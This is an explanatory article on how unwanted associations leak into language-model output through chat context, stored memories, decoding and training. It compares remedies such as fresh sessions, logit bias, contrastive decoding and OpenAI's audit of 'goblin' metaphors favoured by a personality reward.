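*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* comes closer to studying association effects, because it looked at real conversations in which old material reappeared without the user asking for it. In one, the user asked for code that used a method called UMAP, and later for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug.

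GPT-5.2 made at least one error of this general kind in 39% of the conversations. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with random Wikipedia passages or random code of the same length, all 96 errors in the three most common categories disappeared. A few might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway, since the model that labelled the errors was only moderately confident in its labels, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop to zero. The content of the earlier replies must have caused most of these errors.

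Changing the subject within the same chat is no substitute for a new session either. *LLM Task Interference* (2024) tested how models perform when a conversation switches from one task to another. Performance fell for some combinations of tasks, which differed between models, and larger models were affected too.

### Moving the naming task to a new session

The woman with the budgeting app could proceed like this:

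1. **List the settled facts.** The app helps freelancers budget. The name must be one word of at most nine letters, easy to spell and calm in tone.
2. **Write one complete request without the unwanted wording.** "Suggest ten names for a budgeting app for freelancers. Each should be one word of at most nine letters, easy to spell and calm in tone."
3. **Open a new session and send the request.**
4. **Compare the results.** She asks the old conversation for ten more names, mixes the two lists, and has someone who doesn't know which names came from where mark the nautical ones.

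She should repeat the comparison in several new sessions.

She leaves the sailing trip and the instruction to be less nautical out of the request. She also leaves out the rejected names. This is harder because she doesn't want to see them again, but pasting in "not Harbor, Anchor or Keel" would put three nautical names at the start of the new context. She can cross out any repeats herself. If she quite likes Keel, she can keep it on her own shortlist and mention it only when she wants help choosing between finalists.

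If the new lists are still nautical, the word "calm" may be suggesting water, so she could try "plain" instead. The topic of budgeting may also contribute, since its vocabulary includes watery terms such as "cash flow" and "staying afloat". If the names are still nautical after such changes, the association may come from training, and the steps for finding its origin apply.

Laban and colleagues suggest an easier way to write the request after a long chat. The user asks the model, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far," and pastes the answer into a new conversation. But the model writes this summary with all the sailing talk in its context, so it may list "founders met while sailing" among the requirements or describe the desired tone as "calm, like open water". The user has to edit the summary before pasting it.

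One could go further and ask for a single name in each of ten new sessions, so that no suggestion can influence the next. But the model might give the same name every time, just as Claude Opus 4.6 kept telling the same joke about a library. Asking for ten names at once at least encourages the model to vary them.

### When a new session is not clean

A new chat window can look empty when the context is not. Holtzman and West point out that anything in the context may leave traces of its theme in the output, including the system prompt and retrieved documents. Sailing could return to the naming task in at least four ways:

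- a stored memory, such as "The user enjoys sailing"
- custom instructions in which she describes herself and her hobbies
- a project file, such as a business plan that tells how the founders met
- an automatic summary of earlier conversations

The settings for these features differ between providers and change often, so she should check the provider's current help pages before assuming a new chat excludes them.

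Stored memory is the best-studied of the four. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that stores the fact that a user enjoyed the food in Paris, then brings up her meals there when she asks a history question.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested whether models can recognize that a stored preference doesn't apply. In their main example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help him sleep. The task was to choose whether the preference should be ignored, play a supporting part in the answer or dominate it. When a preference should have been ignored, people answered correctly 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5-7B, although the prompt reminded the models to judge whether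 each preference applied.

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the smallest model had the lowest score on this test, so the pattern is far from clear. The task also measures how a model classifies a preference, which may differ from how the model uses it. GPT-5.2, a later model, did very well in Pulipaka and colleagues' test, which scored written answers. However, that test mostly used memories from unrelated parts of life, which are harder to confuse with the request. For example, a preference about music is much easier to confuse with a request for sleep sounds than with a question about taxes.

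Pulipaka and colleagues also found that models applied facts about the user to other people. For example, a user who sails might ask for a gift idea for a colleague and get a suggestion for a sailing book. This resembles Chen and colleagues' result with mismatched names. The effect of memories also did not fade over a conversation. When Pulipaka and colleagues put 150 of their questions at the end of longer chats, the models failed about as often as they did on single questions.

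An assistant can filter its memories before the model reads them, but it may lose useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues tried including only memories that were similar enough in meaning to the question. Their strictest setting cut the average failure rate on irrelevant memories from 50% to 0%, but raised the failure rate on questions that needed a memory from 20% to 97%. When a second model chose the memories instead, failures on irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 31%, and failures to use helpful ones rose from 19% to 27%.

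Hannoon and colleagues kept all the memories and changed only how the prompt presented them, grouping them by area of life instead of giving one long list. Across seven models, the best version reduced leakage by 8.8% on average and preserved the benefit of useful memories. Regrouping takes almost no extra work but leaves most of the leakage in place.

Turning memory off is the better choice for a single task like naming an app, where the request already contains every fact that matters, but it is a poor choice for everyday use because the user would have to restate her preferences in every chat.

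### Editing, summarizing and using a separate agent

A fresh session discards more than the association, and a user with a long conversation may prefer to keep part of it.

**Editing an earlier message** works well when the user knows which message introduced the unwanted association. The woman can delete the remark about sailing from her earlier message and continue from there. Most chat programs then drop the later turns from the new branch, so it works like a fresh session that keeps everything before the edit. It won't help if sailing also came up earlier. Nobody appears to have tested it as a remedy for association effects.

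**Summarizing** keeps the main points of a conversation but discards its wording. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tested replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. The resulting answers were about 25% shorter, and a judge model often preferred them to answers written with the full conversation. Removing the entire history, as happens when a user opens a new session without restating the facts, made answers much worse, even though 36% of the users' messages made sense on their own.

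A summary can preserve quality and still carry over an unwanted association. For example, "The assistant suggested ten nautical names" leaves out Harbor and Anchor but states their theme. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex can shorten long histories in this way, so a user may not notice that an old idea is still in the context. Reading the summary and deleting "nautical" would fix this example.

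**Using a separate agent** means that one model gives a subtask to another, which sees only the instruction it receives and returns the result. A sailing trip left out of the instruction can't influence the second model. But the first model usually writes the instruction, and its context includes the trip. The instruction might request "a name that helps freelancers navigate their finances", which could lead the second model to suggest Compass. The returned names also become part of the first model's context. No published test appears to show how often an association carries over, so anyone using this method should read the instruction before it is sent.

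| Method | What the user loses | Effort | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Everything not restated | Writing one complete request | Low, because the context is short |
| Editing an earlier message | Later turns | Finding the right message | Generating the later replies again |
| Summarizing | Details and exact wording | Checking the summary | Extra calls to write summaries, then a shorter context |
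| Separate agent | Anything the instruction omits | Setting it up and checking the instruction | At least one extra call to a model |

Long conversations use more tokens per request because the context grows with every turn. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, the tenth request includes 4,500 tokens of history, while the complete request for the budgeting app needs fewer than 50. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, the reduced contexts were about an eighth the size of the full ones.

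The same researchers trained a small program to decide, at each turn, whether to include the model's earlier replies in its input. Compared with always including them, this kept more than 99% of the performance and used 87% of the tokens. The saving is modest because the program was trained to preserve answer quality rather than to remove associations, so it had to keep the replies whenever they seemed useful.

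Restating four facts for the budgeting app takes a minute, so a fresh session is clearly the best choice. A novelist who has spent weeks settling characters and plot with a chatbot would lose far more by starting over. If every chapter now ends in a storm, she could carry over a plot summary and the most recent chapter, after removing the storms from both.

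## Changing how the next word is chosen

The remedies so far all change the model's input. The alternative is to keep the input and change decoding, the step in which software picks each token from the model's probabilities. This is useful when a prompt has to keep the troublesome word, and a few decoding methods also apply to associations learned in training. Most decoding methods need more access than a chat window provides.

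An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a model has to complete "He works as a" and only three words are possible:

| Next word | Logit with "yellow" in the prompt | Probability | Logit without "yellow" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| driver | 2.0 | 51% | 0.0 | 11% |
| teacher | 1.5 | 31% | 1.5 | 51% |
| engineer | 1.0 | 19% | 1.2 | 38% |

Mentioning yellow raises the chance of "driver" from 11% to 51%. A perfect remedy would bring it back to 11% rather than zero, since some men do drive for a living.

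### The standard settings

Developers usually use a commercial model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to the model. Many APIs let developers adjust some of the settings below. In the formulas, zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and nᵢ is the number of times it has already appeared in the output.

| Setting | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature T | pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T) | Below 1, likely tokens become likelier still; above 1, the probabilities even out |
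| Top-p | new pᵢ = pᵢ / (total p of the tokens kept) | Keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest |
| Frequency penalty f | new zᵢ = zᵢ − f × nᵢ | Lowers a token further with every use |
| Presence penalty g | new zᵢ = zᵢ − g, if nᵢ > 0 | Lowers a used token once, however often it appears |
| Logit bias bᵢ | new zᵢ = zᵢ + bᵢ | Raises or lowers the tokens that the developer lists |

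At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

Temperature, top-p and the two penalties treat a token the same way whether it is likely because of "yellow" or for a good reason. Top-p can make the problem worse. With p set to 0.8, "driver" and "teacher" meet the cutoff with a combined probability of 81%, so the software drops "engineer". This raises the chance of "driver" from 51% to 62%.

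The two penalties cannot prevent the first mention of a school bus driver, because they normally count only tokens already in the output. They can limit repetition in a long text. In a story about a child named Coral, a frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers the logit of "shell" by 2 after four uses, which divides its odds by about 7. But "wave" and "dolphin" are not penalized until the story has used them too.

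Common values of these settings don't prevent leakage. Chen and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, and *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* used the same value, limited sampling to the 50 most likely tokens, and applied a mild repetition penalty. The models leaked in both studies. Neither study compared different values, so stricter or looser settings might have changed the leakage rates.

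### Lower temperatures and leakage

Temperature is the only setting researchers have varied in a leakage test. Gonen and colleagues ran their 13 models at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The Llama models generally leaked more at lower temperatures, and most with greedy decoding (temperature 0), by all three scoring methods. The GPT models showed no clear trend. For human annotation, the researchers used the temperature at which each family's largest model leaked most, which was 0 for Llama 3 70B and 1 for GPT-4o.

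The Llama result may surprise anyone who thinks of low temperatures as the careful setting. The invented example suggests a reason. The table shows the probability of "driver" at three temperatures:

| Temperature | With "yellow" | Without "yellow" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 51% | 11% | 39 points |
| 1.5 | 45% | 17% | 28 points |

The word "yellow" changes which next word is most likely, and greedy decoding always picks that word even though its lead is narrow. If the unwanted word isn't the most likely one, a low temperature makes it rare and a high temperature makes it more frequent. The best temperature therefore depends on how strong the association is.

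The GPT models may show no trend simply because temperature did not work as expected in OpenAI's API. Gonen and colleagues suspected this because the same prompt at a temperature of 0 gave different answers on repeated calls.

Raising the temperature is at best a partial remedy. In the example, the probability of "driver" never falls below a third, because at very high temperatures all three words become equally likely. In a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, most of the words that become more likely are poor choices. The resulting garbled answers have little to do with yellow, so they can lower the Leak-Rate without being useful. Someone who runs a Llama model at 0 for consistency could reasonably try 0.7 or 1 and repeat the test, but would need to read the answers as well as the score.

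### Banning a word

Logit bias is the bluntest setting. In APIs that follow OpenAI's design, a bias of −100 makes a token practically impossible to generate. The bias adds nothing to the context, so it can't introduce an idea by naming it, as the instruction "don't mention koalas" can.

Banning a token doesn't remove the leaked meaning, which other words can still express. The other words that "yellow" made more likely stay more likely, and the softmax function divides the banned word's probability among all remaining words in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose "yellow" makes both "driver" and "beekeeper" more likely, and "driver" has 50%, "beekeeper" 10% and all other jobs 40%. Banning "driver" doubles the probability of "beekeeper" to 20%.

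An idea can easily remain in a text without the word for it, as it did in Holtzman and West's secret-word stories. That is the aim in the game of Taboo, for which Candussio and colleagues blocked forbidden words during decoding.

Bans can also block words that were not the target. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush et al., 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may write as two tokens, "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first token blocks every word that starts with it, including "cat". A word can also have several tokens, since "yellow", "Yellow" and "yellow" with a space in front are usually separate entries in the vocabulary. The paper cites earlier work on translation in which models replaced banned words with slightly different spellings or closely related forms.

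A developer can check for these problems by hand with one or two words, but not easily with a long list. When Paech and colleagues applied a bias of −100 to 8,000 overused words and phrases in Gemma 3 12B, GPT-5's rating of the quality of its stories fell from about 68 out of 100 to 28. The stories became repetitive and incoherent, with errors in spelling and grammar.

### Going back when a banned phrase appears

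Paech and colleagues built the Antislop sampler to replace such bans. It is meant to remove what they call slop, the stock phrases that make text sound machine-written, and it acts only after the model has written a complete forbidden phrase. Many of these phrases are associations the model learned in training. For example, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often in stories by Gemma 3 12B as in human writing.

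The sampler works like this:

1. The model writes as usual, while the software stores each token along with the probabilities of its alternatives.
2. After each new token, the software searches the text for phrases on the banned list.
3. When it finds one, it deletes the phrase and returns to the position of its first token.
4. It lowers the probability of that first token at that position only, by a factor of 10^(10s). The developer chooses the strength s, from 0 (no ban) to 1 (a factor of ten billion).
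5. It drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, picks one of the rest, and lets the model continue from there.
6. If it picks the same first token again, it lets the phrase stand, because otherwise it could loop forever.

Since the penalty applies at a single position, "cat" remains available everywhere else. The last two steps also allow a *soft ban*, which permits a banned word when no other word fits. Paech and colleagues describe a user who wants an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the banned list. The model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word, "mural", 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 divides the probability of "tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely as "tapestry", which is below the cutoff of a tenth, so the model still writes "tapestry".

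With a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories but fully allowed them when prompted to use them. At full strength, it removed all of them, and GPT-5 rated the stories slightly above the originals. The sampler can also search for patterns instead of fixed phrases, which let Paech and colleagues eliminate sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" from a small Qwen3 model's output.

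These scores count only listed phrases, so they can miss an association that the model expresses in other words. For this reason, Paech and colleagues' software makes at least two passes. It bans a first set of phrases, has the model write again, and adds any new overused phrases to the list. For example, if "school bus driver" is banned in the first pass, the model will probably write about a beekeeper instead in the second.

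Going back slows the sampler down. With 1,000 banned phrases, it wrote 69% fewer tokens per second, so text took about 3 times as long to write. With 8,000, it wrote 96% fewer, so text took about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases, since few people need lists of that size. With a list of ten phrases, the sampler should go back far less often, but they give no figure for a list that short. They also developed a way to train the bans into the model, which avoids the delay.

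Two older samplers show why the list is necessary. XTC sometimes removes the most likely tokens so that the model has to use a less likely one. In the example, it might remove "driver" when the prompt mentions yellow, but it could just as easily remove "teacher" when the prompt doesn't. DRY blocks sequences that have already appeared in the same text, so it won't catch a name that appears once in each of a hundred separate stories.

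### Subtracting the influence of a word

A more precise method runs the model twice for every token, once on the full prompt and once on the control prompt. The difference between the two sets of logits is the influence of the suspected word, and the software subtracts some of it:

z = z_with − a × (z_with − z_without)

The number *a* sets how much to subtract. For a = 0.5, the logit of "driver" becomes 2.0 − 0.5 × (2.0 − 0.0) = 1.0. "Teacher" stays at 1.5, because "yellow" doesn't affect it, and "engineer" rises from 1.0 to 1.1. The softmax function then gives "driver" a probability of 27%.

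| a | driver | teacher | engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 44% | 29% |
| 1 | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 53% | 43% |

At a = 1, the two z_with terms cancel, leaving only z_without. Subtracting a word's whole influence therefore has the same effect as deleting the word from the prompt, but takes twice the computation. Larger values overcorrect: at a = 1.5, the model gives "driver" a lower probability for a man who likes yellow than for a man with no description, which is over-avoidance again.

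The method is therefore worth using only when deleting the word won't work. A writer may want a little of the association, such as one seashell in a story about a character named Coral. Or the word may have to influence some parts of the text but not others, as in a profile that should mention a man's favourite colour but not base his job on it.

#### Where the formula comes from

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) takes the idea from image generators, whose users can list unwanted features in a "negative prompt". Its version starts from the logits for the negative prompt and moves toward those for the wanted prompt. The formula is the same as the one above if the negative prompt is the one with "yellow" and the wanted prompt is the one without it.

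"Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance" tested negative prompts as a way to strengthen instructions. The negative prompt was the default instruction of GPT4All-J, an early open chatbot, and the wanted prompt changed one detail, for example by asking for a sad response. In a blind comparison with 611 votes, people judged that answers followed the new instruction best at a strength of 3, where 75% preferred them to ordinary answers. The answers stayed relevant to the user's question at that strength but became less relevant from 4 upward. In that experiment, it was welcome for an answer to be sadder than the plain instruction would make it, but with an unwanted association, such high values would push the text far past the neutral point.

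*Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) is closer to the problem of irrelevant text. Its method starts with the logits the model produces without the retrieved passage and adds only a weighted share of the passage's influence. This is the same formula with a weight of 1 − a.

The best-known method of this family does the reverse. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, wanted models to rely more on documents in the prompt and less on outdated knowledge. When a document listed Argentina's three World Cup wins, Meta's original LLaMA still answered that there had been two. Their *context-aware decoding* therefore adds the influence of the context instead of subtracting it:

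z = z_with + α × (z_with − z_without)

They set α to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for questions where the document contradicts what the model learned. If "yellow" is part of the context, context-aware decoding makes the leak worse. With α = 0.5, the chance of "driver" in the example rises from 51% to 74%. A developer who uses this method to improve factual answers should check whether it also makes irrelevant words more likely.

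#### Associations with no word to remove

When a model has learned an association in training, the developer has no prompt free of it to compare with, but can write one that strengthens it. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) describes a method that adds text encouraging the unwanted behaviour and computes the next-word probabilities with and without that text. When generating the real output, the method lowers the probability of any word that the added text made more likely.

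For the budgeting app whose names kept turning out nautical, the added text might ask for names strongly associated with the sea. "Harbor" and "Anchor" would become more likely in that second run, so the method would make them less likely in the first. The method catches related words that a list of banned words would miss, and the request for sea-related names never enters the context that produces the app's names. However, Schick and colleagues designed it for biased and offensive text, and the models they used are much older than current ones.

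Context-aware decoding can also reduce an unwanted association by amplifying an instruction that goes against it. In one test, Shi, Han and colleagues asked models for a quote ending in the word "early" and supplied the opening "Better late than". The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA followed the instruction 23.8% of the time with normal decoding and 57.1% of the time with the instruction amplified. For the largest FLAN-T5 model they tested, which had already been trained to follow instructions, the rate rose only from 82.0% to 88.7%. Current models have had even more of that training, so they probably have less to gain.

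#### Implausible words

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) compares two models instead of two prompts. It subtracts the log-probabilities of a very small model from those of a large one, on the theory that both have the same unwanted tendencies and that these are stronger in the small model. In one example, the large model gave much of its probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which the text had already mentioned, and only 10% to the correct continuation, "1961". The subtraction moved "1961" ahead of both.

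Subtracting a small model's predictions can counter contextual entrainment only if the small model has more of the problem. Kukreja and colleagues found that the boost from a random word grows with model size, so the subtraction would leave most of that boost in place and could even increase its relative weight.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues also found a failure that affects the whole family of methods. The large model gave the meaningless token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the small model gave it 8 in 100 trillion. The ratio between them was so large that "NetMessage" scored far above "1961". They fixed this with a *plausibility constraint*, which discards any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability in the large model. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds a similar threshold to the method of Sanchez and colleagues and reports that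 it works well in practice.

Anyone who only wants to remove an association can avoid most of this danger by keeping *a* between 0 and 1. The new logit then lies between the two original ones, so a token that is implausible in both prompts remains implausible. With values above 1, such a token can become likely. For example, if a nonsense token has a logit of −12 with "yellow" and −6 without it, then at *a* = 3 its logit becomes 6 and its probability rises to 98%.

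#### Choosing where to subtract

The control prompt must differ from the original only in the unwanted detail, because the method subtracts the effect of every difference between the two runs. If the control for Henry's birthday dinner leaves out his nut allergy as well as the koalas, the subtraction also weakens the allergy's influence on the output. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that a word with the same probability in both runs gets no boost from the comparison.

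Newer methods also limit where they intervene. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) says that strong contrast disrupts the text where the two runs already agree. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) decides which run to follow at each token by measuring how much the context changes the probabilities and how far the top token leads. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) intervenes only where the model is uncertain, and replaces selected earlier tokens with placeholders instead of deleting them. These methods are meant to improve factual accuracy and reasoning, but a model is also highly uncertain when it chooses among many possible jobs.

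A user can get much the same result by hand. To write the profile of the man who likes yellow, the user first asks for a job in a fresh session that doesn't mention the colour, then puts that job into the prompt for the profile. This amounts to setting a = 1 for the job and a = 0 for everything else, and it works in any chatbot.

#### What the evidence is worth

Researchers disagree about how subtraction affects fluency. In Li, Holtzman and colleagues' human evaluation, people judging coherence chose contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as top-p sampling. *Beyond Logits* (2026), which deals with models that describe images, claims that subtracting logits inevitably harms the quality of the language. It proposes a rival method, so it may overstate the harm, but it describes the same failure with unlikely tokens. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations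 in MLLMs* (2026), which covers the same kind of model, accepts an earlier argument that the gains on a popular test did not reflect a real reduction in errors.

Too much subtraction can also lower accuracy. Sanchez and colleagues tested a small programming model at different subtraction strengths. It solved 11.0% of the coding tasks with ordinary decoding, 11.8% at a strength of 1.1 and 8.6% at a strength of 2.

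According to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), context-aware decoding takes twice the computation of normal decoding because every token needs two runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same figure for contrasting two models, but that is too high when one model is much smaller than the other. Li, Holtzman and colleagues, for example, used a small model with about a hundredth as many parameters as the large one.

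No published experiment appears to report a Leak-Rate for any of these methods. The 11% in the example follows from the arithmetic, but a developer would have to find out how natural a whole story sounds at a = 0.5.

Comparing the two runs is useful even without changing the output. Sanchez and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by the difference between two runs at each step of a sentence about a dragon flying over Paris. Words about dragons and cathedrals ranked highest, and "Queensland" and "1913" ranked near the bottom. The same ranking for a prompt with and without "yellow" would list the words that "yellow" makes more likely, including ones a tester might not have thought to look for.

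### Generating several answers and choosing one

The method that needs the least access to the model is to ask for several answers, each in a new session, and keep one without the association. This works less well the more often the association appears. If a share *q* of answers has it, the chance that all *n* answers have it is qⁿ. Five answers will include at least one without it 92% of the time if q is 60%, but only 23% of the time if q is 95%. Asking again would probably not remove the library from Claude Opus 4.6's joke.

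The rule for choosing an answer matters as much as the number of answers. A good rule is to take the first answer that passes a simple check, such as "his job has no obvious connection with yellow", which keeps the rest of the model's usual variety. Scoring 20 profiles for their similarity to "yellow" and taking the lowest is worse, because it selects for the opposite of yellow and may well return the undertaker. The simple check still excludes every driver, including the 11% who would have been drivers anyway, so it suits a single profile better than a collection that should look like the real world.

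A second model can do the checking, but it has the weaknesses of model judges described earlier. For a task with a right answer, the check can be whether the answer is correct, which is easier to judge than whether a story has too much yellow in it.

Generating five answers costs five times as much as generating one, but a program can request them at the same time and wait hardly longer than for one. Strong subtraction may defeat the purpose of generating several answers, because subtraction can reduce variety. In the programming test, the share of tasks that the small model solved at least once in 100 attempts fell from 22.0% to 17.6% as the subtraction strength rose from 1 to 2.

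### Which controls a developer can use

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can use every method here. Commercial providers do not always offer the settings that these experiments relied on. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in 2024, it fixed temperature and top-p at 1 and both penalties at 0. In 2025, Anthropic's API let users set the temperature but not a logit bias, and it did not return token probabilities. Settings also vary by model, so a developer has to check the provider's current API documentation for the exact model.

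| Method | Fluency | Accuracy | Speed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Worse at high values | More random errors | No change | An API that accepts the setting |
| Token ban | Fine for a few words, poor for long lists | Blocks the word even when it is right | No change | Logit bias |
| Antislop sampler | No loss in its own tests | A soft ban allows the word when nothing else fits | 69–96% lower throughput with long lists | An open model, or an API that continues a given text and returns token probabilities |
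| Subtraction | Disputed, and riskier above a = 1 | Can remove useful context too | About half | Full logits, in practice an open model |
| Several answers | No change | Depends on the check | Several times the computation | Any chatbot |

Of these methods, most people who use a commercial model can only generate several answers or split the request so that the troublesome word is absent when the model makes the choice. Developers with access to logit bias can also ban one or two words that keep coming back.

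An API may also accept a setting and ignore it. A quick test for logit bias is to ban the tokens for "blue", with and without a leading space, and ask for the colour of a clear sky. If the answer is still "blue", the ban isn't working. To test temperature, the developer can send an open-ended prompt such as "He works as a" 20 times at the lowest value and 20 times at the highest, then count the different jobs in each set.

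## Preventing an association from being learned in training

Decoding methods leave a model's weights unchanged, so they have to run every time the model generates text. A company that trains a model can instead change the training so that the model never learns the association, or learns it only weakly. Ordinary users can't do this, although anyone who fine-tunes an open model (trains it further on their own examples) can do it on a smaller scale.

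Developers rarely explain how an unwanted association got into a commercial model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an exception. It gives the history behind the goblin instruction mentioned earlier, using the company's own figures.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models used more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

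OpenAI did not find these numbers alarming at the time. A rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare, and the company has not published how often the word appeared before the increase.

Mentions of "goblin" increased more with GPT-5.4, and their distribution gave a clue to the cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as any other response.

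Part of this difference comes from Nerdy's system prompt, which included instructions to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. But mentions had kept rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected something in training was amplifying them.

### Auditing the reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to a task, a reward signal gives each answer a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to check whether any of its reward signals favoured creatures. The audit worked like this:

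1. Collect answers that the model wrote to the same task during training.
2. Separate the answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" from the rest.
3. Compare the scores that each reward signal gave to the two groups.
4. Repeat this for the other datasets.

The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures in 76.2% of the datasets, while a signal with no such tendency would do so in about half.

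The 76.2% figure does not show how much higher the scores were, or whether they were raised by the word or by the playful style that usually comes with it. A cleaner test would be to replace "there's a goblin in your cache" with "there's a bug in your cache" in one answer and score both versions. If the scores were equal, the style would be raising them, and a model trained without goblins might develop another whimsical habit. OpenAI does not report such a test.

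### How the habit spread beyond one personality

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was in use, yet a third of the goblin mentions were in responses without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. To illustrate with invented numbers, if goblins went from 1 in 50 answers to 1 in 10 with the prompt, they might have gone from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 800 without it. Both would be roughly fivefold increases, although goblins would still be far rarer without the prompt.

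The same weights produce the answers under every personality, so training that makes "goblin" more likely under one prompt can easily make it more likely under others.

Training on a model's own outputs can then strengthen the association. Developers often take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them for *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. If some of the examples mention goblins, the model becomes more likely to mention them, and its next batch of answers may contain even more. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become overused.

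OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. This is plausible, but the two rates could also have risen together because of something else in the training. A more convincing test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, and compare how often each version mentions goblins. That would be expensive, and OpenAI does not report having done it.

### What each remedy achieved

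OpenAI made four changes, and the published evidence for them is uneven:

| Remedy | What it changed | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | The system prompts available to users | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers |
| Removing the reward that favoured creatures | Later reinforcement learning | None |
| Filtering training data that contained creature words | Later training | None |
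| Adding an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex | The context | No count before and after |

Retiring the Nerdy personality probably reduced goblin mentions. If former Nerdy users began to see goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would fall by about two thirds. But the change did not alter the model's weights. OpenAI never offered the personality with GPT-5.5, and that model still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

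GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause and changed the reward and the data, so the increase in GPT-5.5 is not evidence that these changes don't work. The effect of the changes should be visible in later models, but no later report appears to give the figures, so it is unclear whether the habit has ended. If it has, it would still be hard to tell which of the two changes ended it.

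The instruction is the only one of the four remedies whose exact wording is public. Willison (2026), who blogs about language models, posted it on April 28, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* notes that the sentence appears twice in the system prompt. The exception is sensible because a programmer may be writing a game with trolls in it, but the instruction still puts the creatures' names into the model's context.

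#### A small test of the instruction

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal experiment with five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The author sent each model several short prompts, ten times each, with and without the Codex system prompt.

One test prompt asked for the model's favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". Without the Codex prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.4 three times, but neither did with it. GPT-5.5 never answered "goblin" in either condition, so its answers can't show whether the instruction works on the model OpenAI wrote it for.

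The Codex prompt also reversed GPT-5.5's answer when the author asked whether goblins are good or bad. The model answered "bad" ten times out of ten without the prompt and "good" ten times out of ten with it. The instruction about goblins may not be the cause, because the prompt contains a lot of other text that could have changed the answer. A proper control would be the same system prompt without the lines about goblins. OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex this way, so anyone with access to GPT-5.5 in Codex could run the comparison.

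The author took the lack of goblins as evidence against a cause in training, but OpenAI reported that training did cause the habit. The prompts were probably too short and too unlike the tasks in which people had noticed it. Gizmodo describes a Google employee's chat logs, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 used "goblin" several times in one day, apparently in place of a word like "thingy". The Indian Express, in *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*, quotes a user of the same agent software who found that it "can't stop speaking of bugs as 'gremlins' and 'goblins'". A test for an association learned in training should use the kind of task in which the association first appeared.

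### Predicting which texts will affect other answers

OpenAI found the cause after mentions of goblins had spread. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict before training whether a new text will affect unrelated answers.

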